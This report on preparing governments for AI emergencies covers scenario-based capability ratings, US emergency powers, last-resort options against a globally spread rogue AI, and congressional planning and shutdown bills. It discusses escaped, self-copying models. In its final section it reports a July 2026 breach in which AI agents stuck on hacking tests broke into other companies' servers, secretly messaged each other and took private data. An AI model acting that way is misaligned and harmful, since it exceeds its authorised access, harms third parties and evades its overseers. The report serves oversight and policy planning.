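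Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with players who can identify the attacker quickly or whose infrastructure is better protected, to see which changes help. CSIS recommends varying the warning time and how far private companies cooperate. Either comparison would need many more than four runs, because groups of a dozen people vary widely in how they argue and who dominates. The drills need fewer people but should be repeated with different staff on duty, because a plan that depends on one official will fail when that person is away.

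## Response capabilities and legal powers held in reserve

A government needs to hold in reserve both the capabilities to respond to an AI emergency and the legal powers to use them. A drill may show that a lawful order to disconnect a dangerous model takes nine hours, but speeding up the process helps only if somebody has the authority to give the order and somebody else can carry it out.

Suppose the escaped model from the cloud example also turns up at a second American provider, which refuses to disconnect it. Officials would need both the legal power to order a disconnection and a way to identify the machines running the model. If no statute covers the case, they can only ask the provider again, even if they know which machines to cut off. If they have the power but can't identify the machines, they have to shut down the whole data centre or leave the model running. The export order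 of June 2026 had a similar weakness, since apparently nobody could quickly separate Anthropic's foreign users from its American ones.

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed, within a few weeks of each other, serious failures to contain AI agents. At an event about these failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident (LawAI, 2026). In their essay *Radical Optionality*, Arnold's colleagues Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now while quickly building the institutions and legal authorities they may need later. They assume a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years. The case for holding emergency capabilities and powers in reserve does not depend on that assumption,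 because the containment failures have already happened.

### Why a plan for one scenario can fail

Britain's influenza plan was of little use against COVID-19 partly because officials had put the wrong things in reserve. They expected to treat the victims of a flu pandemic rather than stop it spreading, so they planned for large numbers of deaths and stockpiled antiviral flu drugs, which did not work against the new virus. They had no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing.

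Large-scale testing would have been useful against either virus. Officials might have seen this if they had asked which capabilities would help in several different pandemics, instead of preparing thoroughly for the one at the top of their list. The Royal Academy of Engineering later reviewed Britain's risk assessment and recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios.

Having many scenarios does not help if they are all alike. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of the Department of Homeland Security, which in the 2000s used 15 national planning scenarios to work out what capabilities the United States needed. Twelve involved terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities was weighted towards countering terrorism, and it stayed that way long after the main threats had changed.

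AI scenarios are especially hard to rank by likelihood because experts disagree enormously about when particular abilities will arrive, so Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for their variety. They consider four kinds of threat: loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons made with AI's help, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each threat they pick three axes, which are questions with two possible answers, and look for a scenario to fit every combination. The axes for loss of control are whether few or many actors have the dangerous ability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Three axes give eight combinations, so the four threats could produce 32 scenarios, and the library has nearly 30.

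If several stories fit the same combination, the researchers use the most severe one. They concede that another team would choose different axes and get a different library of scenarios. But because they declare the axes in advance, a critic can see what is missing more easily than in a set of scenarios that a committee thought up.

### Rating a capability

The next step is to test each capability against each scenario. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 capabilities and use six ratings, one for the scenario's severity and five for how a capability would perform in it.

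| Rating | What the rater asks | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | 0 or 1 |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | 0 or 1 |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it? | 0 or 1 |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
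| Externalities (X) | How much harm would its use cause? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe) |
| Severity (S) | How bad is the scenario? | 1 (national), 2 (global catastrophe) or 3 (existential) |

The first three ratings are pass-or-fail requirements for a capability. Harm counts as severe if it lasts for years after the measure ends or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

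A government then needs a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. One option is to prefer "no-regret" capabilities, which help in many scenarios without doing severe harm. Another is to buy insurance, meaning capabilities that nothing else could replace in the worst scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues express these rules as counts:

No-regret score = |{s : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2}|

Insurance score = |{s : N = 1, E ≥ 2, S ≥ 2}|

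The vertical bars give the number of scenarios, s, for which all of these conditions hold. Every scenario counts equally, although a government confident in its forecasts could give extra weight to the more likely ones.

One example is the capability "cut off computing power", considered first for a provider that refuses to act. A rater has to begin by deciding when the government would use it. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. On Saturday, when the file leaves the developer's network, the need exists but no official knows about it. By Monday afternoon, the developer has confirmed where the model is running and the provider has refused to help, so the rating starts then.

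Disconnecting the machines could end the emergency, so this capability scores 3 for effectiveness. It is necessary because nothing else would stop a provider that will not cooperate. It scores 2 for externalities because some other customers would lose service for a while. It fails the deployable gate because the government would need a legal power and a way to find the right machines, and probably could not improvise these before the model copied itself again.

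The table gives illustrative ratings for this scenario and three others.

| Scenario | A | D | N | E | X | S | No-regret? | Insurance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped model on rented machines, provider refuses to act | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen model running in an uncooperative country | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No | No |
| Published model helps someone make a pathogen, using an ordinary laptop | 0 | – | – | – | – | 2 | No | No |
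| Rogue agents spread through data centres that hospitals rely on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |

Cutting off computing power scores 1 under the no-regret rule and 2 under the insurance rule. A government that wanted only widely useful measures might leave it out, while one worried about the worst cases would probably build it. Neither rule uses the deployable rating, which matters for deciding when to start. That rating is 0 wherever the capability applies, so the government would have to start before an emergency.

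Some disagreements between raters don't change the scores. If a second rater thought the escaped model had probably left copies elsewhere and lowered the effectiveness rating from 3 to 2, both scores would stay the same. But if that rater also thought hospitals could cope and lowered the externalities rating in the last row from 3 to 2, the no-regret score would double. Because the scales are so coarse, a planner should look closely at any rating that is at a threshold.

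### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and describe the numbers as illustrative.

Coordination, both among the government's own institutions and with other countries, ranked first under most of the rules. If that result holds, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk it is willing to accept. As cheap measures, Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which companies and foreign regulators officials already have working relationships with.

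The agreement between rules means less than it seems to, because most of them require an effectiveness of at least 2. The order changes under a rule that counts only decisive capabilities, those with an effectiveness of 3. Cutting off AI systems already in use then qualifies in 32 percent of scenarios, more than any other capability, and getting institutions to work together qualifies in only 4 percent. Coordination therefore helps a little in almost every scenario but rarely ends a crisis by itself.

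The other main finding is that some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90 percent chance of having each of the 12 ready, and these chances were independent, it would have only about a 28 percent chance of having all 12 ready. If the ratings are right, a government that prepares half of what it needs for loss of control may get much less than half the benefit.

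That condition is far from certain, because the result depends on raters' judgments about which capabilities could replace others. Nobody has responded to a serious loss-of-control emergency, and responders under pressure may find substitutes that raters would miss. The number of indispensable capabilities also varied as much within each kind of threat as between kinds, so a planner who knows only that a case involves loss of control can infer fairly little about what it will require.

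The pilot also estimated the gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise in time. The gap was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, compared with 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyberattacks, where existing health and cybersecurity agencies can do some of the work. The direction of these differences seems plausible, even if more raters would change the figures.

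Mengesha and colleagues assume a generic competent government, so their ratings do not show which capabilities a real government already has. They also do not say when to invest in each one. Before spending money, American officials would need to check which measures current law allows.

### What existing US law allows

The United States has several emergency powers, though Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind. A provider that refuses to cooperate would be a useful test of how far those powers extend.

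The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency with a signature. The declaration unlocks more than a hundred powers in other laws, and the president has to name the ones the government will use, but it does not itself require AI companies to do anything. Few of these powers suit an AI emergency. Perhaps the closest fit is a separate wartime power in the Communications Act, which lets the president close or take over wire communication facilities and might cover parts of the internet. The president can use it only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, which would be hard to justify if a company's own model had escaped.

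The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is more useful when there is a foreign connection. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign person or state has an interest. The government could order an AI company to stop serving a foreign hacking group, or a cloud provider to stop renting it machines. It can also freeze property while it investigates. These orders can take effect the same day.

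IEEPA would probably not apply to an American company's model on an American company's servers unless a foreigner was involved. In the first hours of an emergency, officials may not know whether one is involved. The act also exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok persuade judges to block President Trump's attempted ban in 2020. A developer that had published its model weights might make the same argument.

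Setting up standing arrangements under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act can be slow. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to use the act to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department did not propose the rules until January 2024.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the government more direct power over American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. In an emergency, the government could make a cloud provider supply computing power to analyse a rogue model, or make a security firm start work on the problem that day. Under Commerce Department rules, companies normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or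 reject a priority order, but the government can require an answer within six hours if the order responds to a disaster that has already happened.

The act also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order used that authority to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models.

Congress designed the Defense Production Act to obtain goods and services, so it is poorly suited to stopping an AI model. Government lawyers might try to stop one indirectly by claiming the provider's machines for federal work, which would push the model off them. That would stretch the law, and the provider could challenge it in court. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must also find that the material in question is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, a condition that fits a shortage of AI chips much better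 than an escaped model.

The original 1950 version of the act would have covered the refusing provider more clearly because it included a power to requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Most of the government's remaining DPA powers will also expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts again. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) recounts that Congress had already moved the date from January to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the text that moved it to December 11, and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* also lists the DPA among the laws extended. The extension was part of a stopgap spending law that the president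 signed on September 2 (GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports the votes as 90 to 6 and 370 to 48).

The Defense Production Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone's guide to that lapse, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, explains that agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably still place orders under some existing ones. To be able to use cloud providers in an emergency, the government could therefore sign suitable contracts with them while the act is in force.

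CISA's emergency directives work quickly but cover very little of the AI industry. During the SolarWinds breach in December 2020, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected software by noon the next day. It could do the same with a dangerous AI product. The developer would lose its federal customers but could go on serving everyone else, and an escaped model on a private company's machines would keep running.

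Expedited rulemaking lets an agency regulate faster, but only in areas where Congress has already given it authority. In September 2021 President Biden announced an emergency workplace rule requiring COVID-19 vaccination or testing at large employers. Even with a special emergency procedure, the Labor Department took about eight weeks to issue the rule. The Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022, finding that the department probably lacked the authority. A rule about AI models would face the same question of authority, and even a valid one would come too late for an emergency that unfolds in hours.

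| Power | Could it make the second provider disconnect the model? | Likely time to an order |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency declaration | Not by itself | Hours |
| IEEPA | Yes, if a foreign person or state is renting the machines | Hours |
| DPA | Only indirectly, by claiming the machines for federal work | Hours, if officials have prepared the order |
| CISA directive | No, unless the machines run systems for a civilian agency | Within a day |
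| Expedited rule | Only if a statute already covers the provider | Weeks |

These estimates assume that lawyers have done their work in advance. The powers are strongest when the attacker is foreign or when the government needs to buy something. They are weakest when an American company's AI system has escaped without anyone's help and another American company will not switch it off. Bills in Congress would fill this gap by letting the government order a shutdown directly.

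The government may also need the power to demand information, because it cannot use any of these laws well without knowing what a model can do and where it is running. Egan and colleagues recommend that the White House and CAISI prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation proves inadequate. Officials could draft the legislation now and let Congress decide when the companies' cooperation has fallen short.

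### Options of last resort

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games suggested using electromagnetic pulse weapons against rogue agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines that idea and two others: shutting down the global internet and releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. The paper covers only extreme cases, in which an AI that threatens humanity or the US government's survival has spread, or probably will spread, around the world. Each option had to have global reach and be one the United States could carry out alone and at short notice.

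The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons detonated high above the Earth. It might damage the electronics the AI depends on, but nobody can say how much, because buildings and ordinary surge protection would shield many machines. It would probably do enormous damage to power grids. Other nuclear states could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulse might also destroy equipment people needed to keep fighting the AI, while the AI kept running on protected machines.

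An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. This would be difficult because thousands of organisations in many countries run the internet, which is designed to keep working when parts of it fail. A capable AI might find other routes, and even a successful shutdown would only contain it. People would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet, while hospitals, banks and emergency services struggled to function.

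Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work, but they are still speculative. One kind would spread through computer systems and compete with the rogue AI for computing power. The other would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. To beat an adaptable opponent, such a tool might need so much independence that people lost control of it too. Its operators could give it whole data centres, which might be an advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal computing power from scattered machines.

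Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing that situation is essential. The study considered only what the United States could do alone and quickly, so it does not show that every response would fail. That scope excluded local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which Vermeer says are probably critical to any overall strategy. Planning with other countries in advance would also make more options available. For example, several governments might agree on how each would isolate infected networks on its own territory.

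The two destructive options would also rate poorly under the method above. They would cause severe harm, so they fail the no-regret rule everywhere. They could count as insurance only if they had a reasonable chance of working, and Vermeer's analysis gives little reason to expect that. Governments would probably do more good by spending money for extreme cases on research into better tools and on joint plans for cutting off data centres.

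### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Giving a government more emergency powers also gives it more chances to misuse them. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress refused to provide all the money he wanted. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution and the House could not override the veto.

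A power to stop AI systems would be tempting to misuse. An administration could threaten a company that had criticised it, or switch off a popular chatbot just before an election and say that its evidence for doing so was secret. The company might win in court months later, after its customers had moved to a competitor.

Officials who lack a suitable power will probably stretch one meant for something else, as the export order of June 2026 suggests. A narrow law that specifies the evidence required and limits each order to particular machines could be safer than improvising with trade rules, but only if it replaces the broader powers for such cases. Otherwise, a president could pick whichever power has the fewest conditions.

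Expiry dates are the most familiar safeguard. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals of the Defense Production Act (DPA) since 1950, so expiry dates have mostly not ended its powers. They did make Congress reconsider the act, and in 1953 it dropped four of the original seven parts. The DPA's lapse in 2025 also shows the risk that a power could expire just when the government needs it.

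Putting the expiry date on each use of a power may work better. H.R. 7688, a bill to renew the DPA until 2031, would limit each use of government control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year, which the president could extend by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment to another bill in June with the same limit. The Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0 in April, so the idea has support in both parties. But a year is much too long for an order to shut down an AI model, which could put a company out of business in a few weeks.

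The same bill would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. In an AI emergency, the president could usually meet this requirement alone by declaring a national emergency. The president also decides whether an emergency continues, despite benefiting from it, as the annual renewals of the Iran emergency show. Several reform bills since 2019 would end a declared emergency after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue it.

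Courts can provide a more independent check, though their speed varies widely. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills less than two months after it began. In February 2026 the Court ruled that IEEPA did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, about a year after importers began paying them. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, especially when the evidence is classified.

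American surveillance law lets the government act quickly and still involve a judge. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent at once, but has to apply to a special court within seven days. Congress could write a similar rule for AI. An order to disconnect machines would take effect immediately and lapse after a week unless a judge extended it, and the provider would have to preserve the data so that a wrongly accused customer could get it back.

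An order that expires automatically could lapse while a dangerous model is still on the machines. The judge should therefore have to decide only questions that can be settled in a week, such as whether the model is still there and whether a less damaging measure would contain it. CAISI could examine the machines and give evidence. If its staff could not finish in time, the judge could allow one more week and require the government to pay the provider for lost business.

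## US bills that order the government to plan

Congress can order an agency to prepare for an AI emergency without giving it any power to stop one. Such an order requires officials to produce, for example, a strategy, a study or an exercise, usually by a fixed date. If a cloud provider refused to disconnect an escaped model, this planning would help only a little, because officials would still need a law to make the provider comply.

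The table lists the main measures since 2022. In some of them planning is a small part of a larger scheme.

| Measure | Main sponsors | Agency | Product | Deadline after enactment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (2022) | Portman (R), Peters (D) | DHS and its disaster agency, FEMA | Risk assessment, strategy for catastrophes, exercise | One year for the assessment, none for the strategy | Law; assessment published in October 2024 |
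| Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to AI Threats (2023 and 2025) | Markey (D), Budd (R) | Health and Human Services | Strategy | 180 days | Sent to committee both times |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Romney (R), Reed (D) | Commerce | Review office, study every two years | 180 days for the office, three years for the first study | Died with that Congress |
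| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy | Testing programme, oversight plan | 90 days for the programme, 360 for the plan | Sent to committee |
| AI Futures Steering Committee (2025) | Part of the fiscal 2026 defence act | Defense | Policy on highly advanced AI, report | Fixed date: January 31, 2027 | Law; report not yet due |
| AI Research and Threat Assessment Act | Sherman (D) | NIST | Research grants, threat assessment programme | None in Sherman's summary | Not enacted |
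| Great American AI Act (2026) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | CAISI | Toolkit, reporting channel, yearly report | 180 days for the reporting channel | Discussion draft |

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The oldest of these measures does not mention AI by name. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, which now contains most of the act, lists examples of the threats covered, including pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". That wording is broad enough to include AI, and DHS interpreted it that way.

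The act required DHS and FEMA to send Congress an assessment of global catastrophic risks by December 23, 2023, and requires another every ten years. The agencies must then add an annex to each federal interagency disaster plan, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe. Within a year of adding the annex, FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy. DHS then has another year to give Congress an after-action report.

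The annex has no deadline. The dates for the exercise and the report depend on the annex, so DHS could put off all three indefinitely without missing a deadline.

The strategy deals with the consequences of a catastrophe, whatever its cause. Planners must assume that several levels of infrastructure are down, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much, perhaps because of a cyber conflict. These conditions resemble those in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. The strategy must cover supplies of basic goods, which Gruetzemacher also wants to strengthen. It would not help anyone find a rogue system or decide whether to cut it off. The act gives DHS no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

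Portman's first version was more ambitious. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have made the president set up an interagency committee within 90 days, co-chaired by a senior White House representative. The president would also have had to report on whether the government's plans to keep running would survive a global catastrophe, and to propose a budget for them. The committee that handled the bill removed this text, and neither requirement is in the law.

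A smaller cut matters most for AI: the law drops the first version's requirement that the assessment review how well intelligence collection, early warning and detection systems worked for particular threats. The law also leaves the director of national intelligence off the list of officials DHS must involve, although DHS can add anyone. Planners worry that the government might not notice a theft of model weights or an escaped model in time, and a review of warning systems could have examined that risk.

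RAND (2024) wrote the assessment at the request of DHS and FEMA. It covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND judged that the overall risk had been growing in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. According to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, DHS published the assessment around October 30, 2024, about ten months after it was due to Congress.

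The assessment was ten months late, but the schedule for the next one matters more. This one came out before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before Anthropic judged a model too dangerous to release, and DHS does not have to produce another until December 2033. An AI chapter goes out of date within months, so a ten-year interval that may be sensible for supervolcanoes is too long for AI. DHS can update that chapter sooner but is not required to.

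Outsiders can't easily tell whether the later steps have happened. FEMA keeps some of the interagency plans and their annexes off public systems because they contain sensitive information. The results of the large national exercises are also private, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2024). These exercises take place every two years and alternate between attacks and natural disasters. The 2022 exercise simulated an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, and another exercise began in April 2026. A newer Congressional Research Service report found that the government has no formal system for tracking what it learns from the exercises, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. So even if FEMA has tested the strategy, the lessons may not have reached anyone beyond the participants.

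### A public health strategy for AI threats

In July 2023, Senators Ed Markey (D-Massachusetts) and Ted Budd (R-North Carolina) introduced a bill proposing a narrower and more easily enforced duty, along with a companion bill on assessing the biological risks of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Senators Want Assessment of AI Created Biosecurity Threats*, Markey argued that the federal government had been slow to deal with earlier technologies and should not repeat the mistake.

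Senators tried again in February 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025) would give the Department of Health and Human Services 180 days to send Congress a strategy for dealing with the misuse of AI. The strategy would have to cover at least the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment. The department would also have to list its own duties, say how it would measure success, identify what it lacks and explain how it would fill those gaps. The department's preparedness office would then coordinate the responses in the strategy along with those it already coordinates.

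This is a good model for a planning duty, because Congress could check in six months whether the department had complied and later whether it had met its own targets. The strategy would help hospitals and laboratories cope if someone used an AI model to make a pathogen, but it would not cover the model or a loss-of-control emergency. Much of the work would also be useful against a pathogen made without AI, which should appeal to people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about plans aimed at AI.

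The bill contains little to provoke opposition, since it would take only some of a department's staff time and place no requirements on AI companies. Even so, the 2023 version never got past its referral to the Senate's health committee, according to The Lobby News' *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats*. The 2025 version went to the same committee.

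### Planning combined with regulation

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R), Jack Reed (D), Jerry Moran (R) and Angus King (I) published a framework for addressing the most extreme AI risks. It left open whether a new interagency body, an existing department or a new agency should carry it out. In December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on the framework, according to the Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

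The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department within 180 days, led by a new under secretary with experience in national security. Eight other agencies, including DHS, CISA and the NSA, would each have lent the office at least one employee for at least a year. This would have helped the office prepare for an emergency with few extra staff, since it would already have had a contact at each agency it might need to call.

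The office's main job would have been to review models before release and block those that posed serious chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks. It would also have had to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks", with the first study due three years after the bill became law and another every two years after that. Three years is a long wait for a first warning about a technology that changes this fast. Blocking releases would also have done nothing about a model that had already escaped, or one that its developer used only internally. The senators introduced the bill on December 19, about two weeks before that Congress ended. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct.

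In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that came closer to asking for an emergency plan. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing the most powerful models, with some of the testing classified. The programme would use the results to recommend "containment protocols, contingency planning, and mitigation strategies". Within 360 days, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year.

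That plan would have to set out options for any "scenarios of imminent concern" that the tests revealed. The programme would also work out what the government could do, including nationalisation, if artificial superintelligence seemed likely. If Wasil and colleagues are right to expect nationalisation after a loss-of-control warning, it would be better for officials to have thought about the terms beforehand, including how it would end. The bill does not specifically require them to cover that.

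The bill would not require anyone to adopt the containment protocols, and it does not name an agency to use them in a crisis. Its definitions also would not work as triggers for an emergency response. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that answered in English after a user asked for French would qualify. This breadth does little harm in a testing programme that collects data, but an emergency office that used the definition would have to treat trivial errors as emergencies.

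The bill also goes well beyond planning. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls this a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into an active one, and notes that the bill provides no new money. The lack of money is a problem for the planning too, since the department would need to hire the kind of experts CAISI already struggles to attract. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee.

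Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has proposed research rather than a response plan. His office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* says the bill would authorise federal grants and set up a threat assessment programme at NIST. The programme would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and to prevent these traits. Sherman consulted Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and talks of spending "a few million" dollars.

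Some of that research could help with detection, the weakest part of most response plans. Self-replication could become a trigger for a response, because a model that copies itself leaves traces that engineers can look for. Researchers don't agree on how to test for self-awareness, but responders would not need to know about it, because a program spreading through hospital networks is just as urgent whether or not it is self-aware.

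### A Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence

The fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, ordered the Defense Department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must write policy on how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern AI more advanced than any that existed when the act passed, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence. It must also forecast how the technology will develop and study what adversaries are doing with it.

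The committee has advantages over the other proposed bodies. Its leaders are senior enough to get answers from any part of the department, and its report to Congress has a fixed due date of January 31, 2027. Congress also told it to consider systems that do not exist yet, which is unusual for a planning duty.

The committee's work concerns the military's own use of AI, however, and covers adoption as much as risk. If a commercial model escaped, most of the people who would have to respond would be outside the Defense Department. The committee's forecasts might help them prepare, but only if the Pentagon shared them.

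### What the Great American AI Act draft would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026 with four other members from both parties. Most of the text is about transparency, audits, workers and research. Mollenkamp reported in CQ-Roll Call that the draft's three-year override of state laws on AI development had already caused Trahan significant trouble.

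The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would give CAISI some duties that would help in an emergency. CAISI would produce a toolkit for responding to cyber incidents that involve AI, as it would under the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act. It would also send Congress a yearly assessment of security-relevant abilities that models have or may soon acquire. The centre's director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council, which is close to the arrangement that Egan and colleagues recommend.

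The draft's most useful part is a reporting channel that CAISI would have to open within 180 days. Developers would report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, any loss of control and any failure of the measures meant to limit a model's risks. Unlike California's SB 53, the draft would make a theft of weights reportable even if nobody was hurt. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

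Under the draft, the developer in the Friday night example would report to CAISI instead of California's Office of Emergency Services, but it would have 15 days to do so because nobody is in imminent danger. If somebody were, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, and CAISI might hear about it later.

CAISI would have to review every report from a developer, but the draft sets no deadline for the review, and the reporting section does not require the centre to alert CISA, the FBI or the White House. Another clause would bar any government from using information that a company gave the centre as part of its general work to regulate the activity that the information concerns. This could delay the response to a crisis, because lawyers might be unsure whether an emergency order to disconnect a model counts as regulation.

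The draft puts more of the planning on companies. Large developers would have to publish a framework for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, follow it, and review it every year. The government would not have to write down its own response. The section that establishes CAISI would also expire after three years, so any longer-term emergency plan built around the centre would depend on Congress renewing that section.

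### Why the defence act keeps appearing

Both planning measures that became law passed as part of a defence act. Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s, so members attach proposals to it that might never get a vote of their own. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is the best evidence that this route matters, because it was tried both as a separate bill and as part of a defence act. The separate bill went no further after the committee reported it to the Senate on December 13, 2022, according to Congress Docket's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. Ten days later, its revised provisions became law in the fiscal 2023 defence act. Portman's allies in the Senate had prepared for this by filing the act in October as an amendment to another version of the defence bill (Congressional Record, 2022).

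Congress created the pandemic office the same month in a large spending law, so the pattern is not limited to defence bills. The spending law also had to pass, so the pattern probably applies to must-pass legislation in general, of which the defence act is the most regular example.

Mild bills with sponsors from both parties can still fail, as Markey and Budd's have twice. The bills from Romney's group and Hawley may have failed because of their planning duties, because of their controls on companies, or simply because only a few percent of bills become law in any Congress. Two successes are too few to separate these explanations, though bills that control companies do seem less likely to pass. The 24 American experts questioned for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) thought comprehensive federal action on catastrophic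 AI risk was unlikely soon. The AI Kill Switch Act and the other regulatory bills of late 2026 will test that judgment.

Presidents can also order planning without Congress, as Trump did in the AI Action Plan. This is faster than passing a bill, but the next president can drop the work more easily than if a statute required it.

Supporters of AI emergency planning should therefore draft a provision of a page or two for the next defence act. Experience with the 2022 law suggests that each product needs its own calendar date, so that a late plan does not also delay the exercise. The plan should name the office that will use it, and officials should revise it every year instead of every ten. DHS should publish a short summary of whether the exercise took place and how many of the problems it revealed have been fixed. The provision should also require a list of the legal powers that officials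 found they lacked. The 2022 act already asks DHS to recommend additional authorities for carrying out its strategy, but that request, like the annex, has no deadline.

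## US bills that let the government stop an AI system

Several newer bills would let officials make a company switch off an AI system, a power the planning bills do not include. Sponsors released the newer bills after July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and they often cite that incident in support. The incident is also a good test of whether the powers would work.

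The bills contain three kinds of power. The first is to block the release of a new model to customers and the public. The second is to halt a model already in use, including one that its developer uses internally. The third is to limit how fast a company can make its models more capable, for example by capping the computing power it uses for the next one. A power to block releases would not have helped with the July breach, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

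### The July 2026 breach

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the breach began when AI agents stuck on very difficult hacking tests went looking for answers on other companies' systems. Agents that were supposed to work separately left each other messages and shared what they found. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

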